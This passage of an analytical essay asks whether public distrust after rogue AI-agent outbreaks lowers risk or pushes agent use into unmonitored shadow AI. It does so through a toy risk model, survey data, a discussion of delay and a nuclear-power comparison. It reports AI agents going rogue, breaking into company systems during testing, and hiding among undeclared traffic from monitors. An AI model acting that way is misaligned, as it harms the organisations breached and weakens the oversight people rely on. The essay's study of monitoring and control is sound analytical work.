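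This calls for a correction to premise D2. People can refuse only what they recognise as an agent's work, as D2 holds, but a large company can also recognise some agents that don't announce themselves. Muse was also easier to recognise because Meta had launched it publicly and millions of people know the company. A small shop has fewer ways to detect agents, and it has less to look for when the agent is obscure.

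In August 2025, Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries much of their traffic, complained that Perplexity was using undeclared programs to collect pages from sites that had refused its declared ones. Perplexity disputed this. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic inventory of 30 deployed agents, found no established standard for how agents should behave on websites, and most of the 30 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Many agents are therefore undeclared because nobody requires a declaration, so refusals don't explain all undeclared traffic.

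There is no reliable count of the purchases or bookings that undeclared agents make, and any count would miss the agents that escape detection. The disputes began for commercial and security reasons. Amazon sued eight months before the break-ins of July 2026, and it earns money from the advertising that agents skip. The case helps show how developers respond to a refusal, but it doesn't measure the effect of public fear.

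The shop doesn't know an agent is placing the order, though the customer does and the developer can keep a log. Whether this is hidden delegation depends on whether the website has an oversight role. A grocery shop mostly doesn't, and a customer who checks the delivery is still responsible for the order. A bank does, because its fraud checks depend on knowing who is moving the money. An undeclared agent at a bank is therefore a clearer example of the outcome predicted in the displacement argument than one at Amazon.

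### Less hostile firms and countries

Refused work can also go to someone who has no objection to agents. A shopper whose assistant can't get into one store can send it to another. Waymo's robotaxi service kept growing after Cruise stopped. These moves don't need to be secret, so they may not add to the displaced share. They still weaken the brake argument, because total delegation hasn't fallen as much as the first firm's records suggest.

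Outsourcing can hide where refused automation goes. A bank might ban agents and then buy document checks from a contractor that uses them without telling the bank. The bank's managers, customers and regulators may then all believe that people are doing the checking. Outsourcing is also the easiest way for a firm to relocate automation while reassuring the public, since the firm can truthfully say that it runs no agents of its own.

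Employees who want to use AI can also move to less restrictive firms. In PagerDuty's survey, 75% said they would be likely to look for a new job that offered better development of their AI skills, and 77% thought their company's AI restrictions limited their growth or career mobility. People who say this in a survey may not act on it, and the question about a new job concerned training rather than freedom from restrictions. But if even a small number of keen users did leave, shadow AI would fall at the restrictive firm, which might conclude that its ban had worked, while open delegation rose at its competitors.

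Attitudes toward AI differ enough between countries to make it conceivable that automation refused in one would move to another. The University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The survey took place well before the July incidents, so the gap may have changed since.

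However, public trust is a poor predictor of where the work goes. Many Americans are wary of AI, yet OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States. A firm choosing a location must also consider wages, electricity, data rules and where its customers are. Hostility would affect that choice mainly if it led to laws, lawsuits or lost contracts in one country but not another.

Evidence is lacking that delegated work has crossed a border to escape hostility. The Italian ban offers a faint hint that it could. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared people working on the same projects and found some suggestive evidence that experienced Italians produced less relative to their colleagues in other European countries. Work might start to relocate this way, but the comparison doesn't show that the colleagues took over any of the Italians' work. The ban also lasted only a month, which is too short for a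 company to move a contract or open an office.

If a hostile climate lasted, some work could quickly move abroad. A firm can send programming, translation or customer support to another country with little more than a new contract. Lending and payments are harder to move because they depend on local licences, and a hospital can't relocate its patients. Work that stays local could still shift more slowly, as firms that use agents win customers from firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same kind of competition among states.

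How much work relocates would also depend on how many countries the outbreak affected. A disaster in one country might send work to its neighbours, but one that emptied bank accounts on every continent would leave fewer places where customers still welcomed agents. An employee with a phone can start using a forbidden tool the same day, whatever people abroad think of agents. Shadow AI is therefore likely to account for more of the automation that continues in the first months after an outbreak than relocation does.

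## Compare less delegation with less visible delegation

Suppose a bank's agents openly do 100 tasks a week. After a rogue outbreak, the bank bans agents from 20 of those tasks. Staff do ten of them by hand again and secretly give the other ten to agents on private accounts. Agents now do 90 tasks instead of 100, but the bank can no longer see ten of them. Whether the bank is safer depends on how much more dangerous those ten tasks have become.

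A simple model can weigh the two effects against each other. It doesn't come from the literature, and the numbers in its examples are invented. It has five quantities:

- *V* is the amount of visible delegation before the scare.
- *x* is the amount of visible delegation that friction removes.
- *d* is the displaced share, the part of *x* that continues as hidden delegation.
- *k* is the danger of a hidden unit relative to a visible one, so *k* = 3 means that a task is three times as dangerous when hidden.
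- *g* is the proportional fall in the danger of the remaining visible work because people watch it more closely.

Let each visible unit carry a danger of 1 before the scare, so that the total risk is *V*. Afterwards, the remaining visible work (*V* − *x*) carries a danger of 1 − *g* per unit, and the hidden work (*d·x*) carries a danger of *k* per unit. Subtracting the original risk gives

change in risk = *k·d·x* − *x* − *g*·(*V* − *x*)

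A positive result means hostility has increased risk. At the bank, *V* is 100, *x* is 20 and *d* is 0.5. If *k* is 3 and nobody watches the remaining agents more closely, the hidden work adds 30 and the lost visible work subtracts 20, so risk rises by 10 even though agents do less. If closer watching makes the remaining 80 tasks 15% less dangerous, that subtracts another 12, and risk falls by 2 instead.

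With *g* at zero, *x* affects only the size of the result. Hostility then helps only if *d* is below 1/*k*. When hidden work is twice as dangerous, hostility helps as long as less than half of the refused work continues in secret. When it is ten times as dangerous, the limit is a tenth. This condition is premise D5 of the displacement argument in symbols. The bank's ten displaced tasks each became 2 units more dangerous, which added 20 units, while the ten tasks that agents stopped doing removed only 10.

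Closer watching has a large effect in this example because it applies to 80 tasks, while only 20 were refused. Risk falls instead of rising if *g* is above 12.5%. If the bank had banned 60 tasks, with *g* at 15% and the other values unchanged, risk would have risen by 24, because the bank would have had fewer tasks left to watch.

But the fall of 2 doesn't support the brake argument, because all of the improvement comes from watching. Watching all 100 tasks that closely, without banning any, would have reduced risk by 15.

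### The same hostility and two dangers

Loss of control and gradual disempowerment need separate calculations, because hiding a task can affect them in opposite ways.

For loss of control, *k* is probably above 1. A hidden agent may leave no log that the bank can read, and the bank can't shut down an agent it doesn't know about. For gradual disempowerment, *k* may be below 1. An analyst who secretly has an agent check loan files keeps a job, a wage and formal responsibility for the result. The bank might abolish the post if it knew that the agent could do the work.

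| Danger | *k* | *d* | *g* | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, without closer watching | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | +10 |
| Loss of control, with closer watching | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | −2 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −15 |

For gradual disempowerment, *g* is zero because a better log doesn't increase the bank's need for its staff. In the model, hostility reduces this danger unless all of the refused work continues in secret (*k* = 1).

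The same hostility can therefore reduce one danger and increase the other. Adding +10 and −15 to get an overall improvement of 5 would be a mistake, because the two rows measure different things. Someone who fears a sudden loss of control more than a slow loss of influence could accept both figures and still consider the hostility harmful.

Little evidence supports the value of 0.5 for gradual disempowerment. The closest is *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers in which 16 of about 41 said they disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and three said they wouldn't disclose it at all. These freelancers were still selling their work as their own while using AI for some of it. But the study doesn't report whether they earned less or found fewer clients. Many also didn't mention their AI use because it seemed too common to bring up, which is different from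 hiding it.

There are also reasons to think *k* is closer to 1. The analyst's wage depends on a secret that may come out. An analyst who stops reading loan files also gradually loses the ability to judge them, so the bank comes to depend on the agent without having decided to. If secret use lets each analyst finish twice as many files, the bank may hire fewer analysts. And if the refused work goes to a contractor that quietly uses agents, the bank's own staff lose their jobs, so a low *k* is much more plausible for shadow AI than for outsourcing.

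### How much more dangerous a hidden agent is

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three kinds of measure that help other people deal with an agent's mistakes. An identifier shows that an agent is involved and can show whose it is. If a payment looks like part of a scam, a regulator can use the identifier to find the company that runs the agent and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. Real-time monitoring can pause an unusual action, such as a very large payment, until the user confirms it. Activity logs let investigators work out afterwards what happened. Agents can keep such records automatically, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that this makes their actions easier to follow than those of human agents. Hiding an agent from the people who would read its records gives up that advantage.

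How much is lost depends on how people hide the agent. When an employee uses a private account, the AI company that runs the service can still stop obvious abuse. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids even this check. Chan and colleagues suggest that providers of computing power could oversee large deployments of such models, but a small one would be hard to notice. So *k* is probably higher for agents that people run themselves than for agents they use through private accounts. The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate *k* for either.

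Data on security breaches come closer to a measurement. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. Shadow AI was involved in 20% of the breaches, and an incident with approved AI was involved in 13%. In the 2026 edition, the shares were 43% and 21%, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control*.

Dividing 43 by 21 gives a *k* of about 2 only if organisations had as much shadow AI as approved AI, and the reports don't give the amounts. If there were half as much shadow AI, each unit of it would be about four times as likely to be involved in a breach as a unit of approved AI. If there were twice as much, the risk per unit would be about the same for both.

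In the 2025 figures, breaches involving shadow AI differ little from other breaches. They cost $4.63 million on average, about 4% more than the $4.46 million for incidents with approved AI. Organisations took 247 days to identify and contain them, compared with 241 days for all breaches. Organisations' own security teams found 57% of the shadow AI breaches, compared with 50% of all breaches. This is surprising if hidden use is much harder to notice, but the figures leave out undiscovered breaches.

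These are weak grounds for any particular value of *k*. ComplexDiscovery notes that the sample isn't statistical, that researchers extrapolated the costs, and that IBM sells products the findings support. The two kinds of incident also differ. Those with approved AI were security incidents on a model or application, whereas an employee can cause a shadow AI incident by pasting customer records into a chatbot. Most importantly, the reports measure leaks and their costs, so they provide little evidence about *k* for loss of control, where people can no longer stop an agent.

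The value of *k* also depends on how well firms oversee the agents they approve. In a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, only 12.5% said they could consistently trace what an agent had done from instruction to outcome, and only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. A firm that can't trace or stop its approved agents loses little oversight when a hidden agent replaces one of them, so *k* would be close to 1. Agents outside official systems do seem harder to oversee. Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* reports that 81% of 685 chief information officers lacked full oversight of them. But only 49% of the British officers in the same poll could produce an audit trail to explain an agent's actions, according to TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. The companies behind both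 surveys sell tools for controlling AI.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a modeling study of employees who bring their own AI to work, which found that prohibition leaves about as much risk as the baseline measures do. In terms of the break-even, that would happen if *k·d* were close to 1 and *g* close to zero. The finding depends on the values the study's model assumes, so it shows that prohibition could be nearly useless but not that it usually is.

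### Whether distrust leads to closer watching

The value of *g* is probably above zero in some firms. American banks added monitoring after July, and Business Standard describes companies deciding when people must intervene in an agent's work. It is harder to tell how many firms do this and how much danger it removes.

A survey that IBM commissioned in September gives a rough idea of the first. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* reports on 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of these organisations had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Others may have changed their software or training but not their policy. If only this 40% watched their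 agents more closely, and doing so made the agents 30% less dangerous, the average value of *g* would be 12%, just short of the 12.5% that the bank in the example needed. A scare about another organisation's agents would probably lead to fewer policy changes than an incident within the organisation itself.

Alarm does seem to make organisations willing to spend on security. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that 85% planned to increase security spending after learning what advanced AI could do in cyberattacks, compared with 64% after suffering a breach. The two figures come from different groups, since the 85% covers only organisations that had heard about the new models. The money may also go to encryption or staff training, which don't involve monitoring agents.

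The most detailed evidence on how oversight changes with trust comes from Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models, including use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same period, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

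If distrust simply reversed this change, users would go back to approving every step. They would have more chances to stop bad actions, but wouldn't necessarily notice more of them. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety. It has a commercial reason to prefer fewer approvals, but there is a real danger that people will approve actions without looking. A return to approval might help most in complex tasks, where some form of human oversight covered only 67% of the agents' actions, compared with 87% of their simple actions.

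The study follows people as they gain experience, so it can't show how they would react to a scare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting because they never liked it rather than because they trusted the agent more. People who dislike approving each step might put up with manual approval for a week after an outbreak and then switch it off again.

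Other pressures work against closer monitoring. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 security and IT decision-makers surveyed said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. A manager at the security company Illumio told the site that organisations intend to restrict agents once they understand them better, but rarely do. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 46% of 600 security chiefs surveyed named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting incidents caused by insiders, more than named any other barrier.

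### How undeclared agents give rogue ones cover

An undeclared agent that checks a loan file or buys groceries can contribute to loss of control by making rogue agents harder to find, even if it does its own job perfectly.

Suppose a bank's security team knows that ten rogue agents are among 1,000 undeclared agents using its website, but can't tell which ones. If the team checks 20 undeclared agents a day at random, it will take about five days on average to find the first rogue agent. If most ordinary agents declared themselves and only 200 undeclared ones remained, it would take about one day. If hostility instead led more ordinary users to stop declaring their agents, and the number of undeclared agents grew to 5,000, it would take about 25 days. During an outbreak, the extra 20 days would give rogue agents time to do more damage.

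Checks can do better than random selection because agents leave technical traces. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded visits to a test website by people, ordinary crawlers and agents based on six different software frameworks. A classifier that combined request timing, connection details and behaviour on the page told the three groups apart with 100% accuracy. But in a survey cited by ITPro, 68% of organisations couldn't accurately distinguish what agents did from what people did. Even an organisation that can recognise agents may not be able to tell a rogue agent from a shopping agent, since both can run on the same software and leave similar traces.

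Better screening reduces the number of checks, but the number of undeclared agents still matters. A filter might flag nine of the ten rogue agents and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Among 200 undeclared agents, it would flag about 18, a manageable list, and about half of them would be rogue. Among 1,000, it would flag about 58, and roughly one in six or seven would be rogue. Among 5,000, it would flag about 258, and about one in 29 would be rogue.

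Hostility would increase the number of undeclared agents only if more users started hiding their agents than stopped using hidden ones. Some people who already use undeclared agents might give them up after an outbreak. Many agents are already hard for websites to identify. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can use to recognise them. Six look like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they come from.

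The greater harm may therefore be that agents become harder to identify in the future. If most honest agents declared themselves, an agent that didn't would be suspicious for that reason alone. But developers have little reason to make their agents declare themselves if websites turn away the ones that do. In the model, the cover that hidden agents provide would make *k* for loss of control rise with their number instead of staying fixed.

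### Where the model breaks down

The model adds up danger one unit at a time, but some dangers have thresholds. Hidden agents that can only read loan files may never cause a serious loss of control, however many there are, while a single agent with an administrator's password could. Rogue agents might also need a minimum number of unwatched machines before they could spread faster than people removed them. Ten more hidden agents would make little difference below that number but could make a great deal above it. Gradual disempowerment could have a threshold too, since a strike still works when agents can do a fifth of the jobs but may fail completely when they can do nine tenths.

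The comparison also assumes, for simplicity, that all refused tasks are equally dangerous and equally easy to hide. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) finds that people mostly report using shadow AI for individual knowledge work such as drafting, summarising, coding and data analysis, although some use it to communicate with customers or support operational decisions. Payments and other work that depends on company accounts are harder to hide.

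Which tasks staff hide can change the answer. Suppose the bank's 20 refused tasks consist of ten drafting tasks, each with a danger of 0.2, and ten payment tasks, each with a danger of 1.8. Their total danger is still 20. Staff secretly delegate nine of the drafting tasks but only one of the payment tasks, so the displaced share is still 0.5. With *k* at 3, the hidden work adds 3 × (9 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8), or 10.8. Risk then falls by 9.2 instead of rising by 10. If staff hid nine payment tasks and one drafting task, it would rise by 29.2. A survey that counts hidden tasks without recording their type can therefore suggest that risk rose when it fell.

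All the values can also change over time. If the bank's managers become less watchful and *g* falls from 15% to 5%, the fall of 2 in the first example becomes a rise of 6. The displaced share, *d*, might grow as agents improve and become harder to do without. If *k* is 3 and no one watches more closely, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.5 would turn a fall of 8 into a rise of 10. Employers could keep *d* down by finding hidden use and offering staff an approved alternative, but few look for hidden use regularly. In IBM's 2025 report, only 37% of the organisations had an AI governance policy, and only 34% of those regularly audited for unapproved AI.

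## Judge what a delay would be worth

A bank that puts off from 2027 to 2029 its use of agents for loan decisions avoids the mistakes those agents would have made in between. If it then adopts them as carelessly as it would have in 2027, it has only postponed the danger. Premise B4 of the brake argument therefore requires that the delay last long enough, and that people use it well enough, to leave them safer in the end.

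A refusal that lasted for decades would help even if nobody did anything with the time. After a shorter one, people are better off only if safety researchers have learned something, governments have passed better laws, or firms have kept staff who can still do the work without agents.

### Slower use and slower development

When customers refuse AI agents, adoption slows, but companies can keep developing the underlying models. The agents available at the end of the delay will therefore be more capable than the ones people refused.

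METR tracks this progress by the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June, Anthropic estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, after a one-year delay, models could complete tasks about eight times as long.

Suppose two firms consider using agents in January, when the best model can handle one-day tasks. The first firm starts at once. Its agents move on to two-day tasks in May, four-day tasks in September and eight-day tasks the following January, and its managers see what goes wrong at each length. The second firm waits a year, so its managers, who have never supervised an agent, start with agents that can handle eight-day tasks.

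If the second firm still starts with one-day tasks, the wait will have made it safer, because the newer model will probably do them more reliably. But its competitor has a year's head start, so the second firm will be tempted to skip those tasks to catch up.

The factor of eight is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a newer doubling time of about 3.6 months, from METR's November update. At that rate, the tasks AI can finish would become ten times as long in a year. Faisal also reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

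The growth rate seems more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A task estimated at five days could really take about two days, or more than two working weeks. The check couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time too.

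Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do on real research tasks. He says the length of task that agents inside OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would suggest. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on tasks half that length, so the task length agents could handle at a 23% success rate at least doubled in seven months. Even one doubling every seven months would more than triple that length during a year's delay.

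Slower use of agents helps against gradual disempowerment no matter what the laboratories do in the meantime, because people lose their leverage only as agents take over their work. Loss of control over AI also depends on how capable the models are and what developers let them do inside their own companies. A boycott changes neither unless it slows development too.

### Whether lost sales would slow research

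Lost sales could still slow development by reducing the money for research, but that money depends only loosely on sales. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, nearly five times its third-quarter revenue. If customers had spent a fifth less that quarter, its revenue would have been $3.4 billion lower. The $81 billion could cover a shortfall of that size every quarter for almost six years. The money would run out sooner in practice, because Anthropic has other uses for it and the shortfall would grow with its revenue.

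But investors buy shares because they expect future customers. If an outbreak convinced them that firms would never trust agents, the next $81 billion would be much harder to raise, and research could suffer more than the lost sales alone would suggest. A few weak quarters probably wouldn't have that effect.

A smaller budget would mainly mean less computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and that METR attributes most of it to the use of AI in research. Computing power could still matter, since METR was explaining only the change in speed and not all of the progress. But a laboratory that had to save money could keep its research agents and cut elsewhere. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents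 for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. These answers are only opinions, but they suggest that a modest cut in computing power would hurt the researchers less than losing the agents.

The laboratories slowed some of their development in 2026, while their sales were growing. In September, after trouble with its own agents, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. Later that month it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

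On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had completed the largest share offering on record, and ABC News reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic, though a share price can move for many reasons in one day.

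Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs and would use the computing power for the later stages of training. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

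In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) compares that delay with a rule that would make developers wait before using a new model in AI research. His own organisation, the AI Futures Project, built the model behind his estimates, which are the middle values of very wide ranges.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
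| Wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days before using a new model in AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days before using a new model in AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Delay of six weeks to one initial training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

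The last figure is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this figure. The first four rows assume that the rule covers every improvement in the AI models, starting in January 2027 for the longer wait, an assumption he calls generous.

His figures are only as reliable as his model, but they show that a delay in one activity can delay AI development as a whole by far less time. Six weeks without training a model may gain only days if research continues. A year of customers buying fewer agents may also delay development very little.

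### What researchers could do with an extra year

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) makes the best-known case for more time. Amodei concedes that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer on their own. He compares learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes that if researchers spent "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his plans for the time include longer testing and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model.

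Amodei wants developers to improve their models more slowly. If the public refused agents, his researchers would have an extra year to work, but the models would keep changing during that year. Only some of what the researchers learned about today's models would apply to later ones.

Others doubt that a year or two would be enough even if development did slow. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that American developers can't take that long without an agreement with China, because their lead is too short. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely. Nobody can settle this from past experience. If alignment needs a decade of research, a short delay would still help a little, but much less than Amodei hopes.

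Some evidence suggests that laboratories would use extra time for safety. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew significantly faster after its response to the Hugging Face incident. The company hired people for this work and moved others from elsewhere. It did so because it had seen what its own agents could do, so again no boycott was needed.

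### Laws that arrive in time

A delay could also give governments time to act, but only if it slows what they want to regulate. Suppose a country needs two years to pass and enforce a law on the most capable models. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in that time, whether or not people shop with agents. But if banks hold back from automated lending for two years, legislators can set rules on appeals before the banks have dismissed the loan officers who would hear them.

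*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation of the harder kind. It would require risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside each company and a speed limit on the use of AI to build its successors. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi supports most of the proposal but worries that companies could satisfy the risk assessments only on paper, and notes that the laboratories are already giving evaluators less access than they promised.

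Governments may not want the extra time. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September plan on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Angry voters could change a government's mind, but the law would then come from their political pressure, and the months in which they bought fewer agents would have contributed little to it.

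### Keeping people who can do the work

Skills are the gain that depends most directly on slower use, because they fade once agents do the work.

A study of doctors gives some idea of how quickly this can happen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The AI also only assisted the doctors, and an agent that did the whole job would leave them with even less practice.

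A delay only postpones such losses. A bank with 100 loan officers that stopped hiring once agents arrived and lost a tenth of its remaining officers every year would have 59 left after five years. If hostility kept the agents out for the first two years and the bank replaced leavers during that time, it would have 73 after five years, but it would still fall to 59 two years later. The bank would gain something lasting only if it used the two-year delay to set up a way of training people that continues after the agents arrive.

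Judgement is probably the most important skill for a firm to keep. Faisal reports that no model reached the required standard on judgement-heavy work in METR's November results. A firm that kept only its hardest decisions for staff could still run out of people able to make them, because staff learn on the routine cases that firms hand over to AI first.

Delay also has a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone using the time well. While it lasts, employers and states still need people, so people keep their leverage. They lose that leverage when the delay ends, unless they have used it to secure something more permanent.

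### What people learn by using agents

Developers also learn from how people use AI agents, so refusing to use them would limit that learning. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its systems, and that learning from real-world use is therefore critical to making them safer. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The company earns money from releases, so the approach suits it, but the approach also rests on a sound statistical point.

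Suppose a flaw appears on average once in every million tasks. If agents do three million tasks a month, the chance that nobody encounters the flaw in a given month is about 5%. If hostility cuts the number of tasks to one million, the chance rises to 37%. A mild slowdown makes little difference, since at 2.7 million tasks the chance is still only 7%. The delay is most harmful if people refuse agents almost entirely while the models keep improving. The flaw may then first appear in an agent that works for a week at a time, whereas earlier it would have spoiled only an hour's work.

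The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument for the most dangerous failures. Models broke into other companies' systems while their developers were testing them, and ordinary customers played no part in the discoveries. Besides, people can learn from a failure only if someone tells them about it. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. For four months, other developers could learn nothing from it. Other people also learn nothing when an employee secretly uses an agent and quietly repairs the damage.

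In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a case for slowness that better supports the brake argument. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and rules can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, which would give society time to adapt.

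If they are right that AI changes the world mostly through adoption, slowing its use matters far more than the laboratories' continued progress would suggest. But they also say adoption is already slow, which makes a further delay worth less. The slowness they describe comes largely from firms trying an agent, finding that it isn't reliable enough, and giving it more to do once it is. A firm that refuses to use agents doesn't learn when they are reliable enough. Much of the value of a delay also depends on where the danger arises, and their view will do little to reassure anyone who fears that loss of control will begin inside a laboratory, before adoption starts.

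### What replaced nuclear power

Nuclear power is the obvious historical test, because accidents turned the public against it and economists have studied the effects. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that construction of new reactors fell sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, mainly in democracies. Countries burned more fossil fuel than they otherwise would have, and they estimate that the resulting air pollution led to the loss of roughly 300 million years of life worldwide. That estimate depends heavily on how many reactors countries would have built without the accident. In the United States, for instance, high costs had already stopped new orders.

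There is a more precise estimate for Germany, which shut down about half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data on power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal-fired plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. It estimates that the shutdown cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution, and judges that this exceeded any plausible benefit from avoiding accidents.

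This history partly supports the brake argument, since public fear can hold a technology back for decades, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But the fear didn't make people safer, because a deadlier technology replaced the one they rejected. Refusing to use agents could also do harm. If a hospital turns away an agent that reads scans well and an exhausted doctor misses more tumours, the refusal harms patients. An estimate of what a delay is worth should count that harm as well as the danger from agents.

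The comparison with nuclear power fails in two places. The coal that replaced nuclear power was known to kill people, and doctors could count the deaths. When a bank refuses to use agents, its clerks go back to doing the work, and nobody has shown that clerks are more dangerous overall. Bans on nuclear power also led to little hidden use, because an engineer who disagreed with a ban couldn't run a power reactor at home. An analyst who disagrees with a ban on agents can run one on a laptop.

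The biggest difference is that AI developers depend less on public demand to improve their technology. Reactor builders improve largely by building reactors, so the refusal to build them also held back the technology. When France began a new reactor at Flamanville in 2007, after a long gap in construction, lost expertise contributed to the delays, and the plant joined the grid 12 years late. AI developers can test models on their own servers and use them for their own research, so an agent can keep improving even if it is unpopular.

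## Choose restrictions that do not drive automation out of sight

After a rogue outbreak, a bank that no longer trusts agents could ban them, take away some of their powers, require a human to sign off on their work, or give staff one approved tool in place of all others. Its insurer could refuse to pay for the agents' mistakes. All of these add friction, but some give people much more reason to keep using agents in secret than others do.

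Restrictions can be compared by how much risky delegation they prevent and how strongly they reward concealment. The first measure excludes harmless uses and anything the restriction can't reach, such as internal deployment. The second is how much someone gains by hiding an agent instead of giving it up or following the rules. A restriction that stops a lot of risky work can still raise overall risk if the displaced share is above the break-even point.

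The restrictions also differ in who pays for them and in the traces that evasion would leave.

| Restriction | Who bears most of the cost | How evasion would show |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's ban | Staff, who do the work by hand again | Each person still finishes as much work as before the ban |
| Recall from the market | Developers and their customers | More people download models they can run themselves |
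| Limits by task | Firms, which need people for the other tasks | Work on the forbidden tasks speeds up without extra staff |
| Records and human sign-off | Firms, which pay the people who approve | Approvals take seconds and almost never end in a refusal |
| Approved tools | Employers, which pay for licences and support | Staff keep private accounts alongside the approved one |
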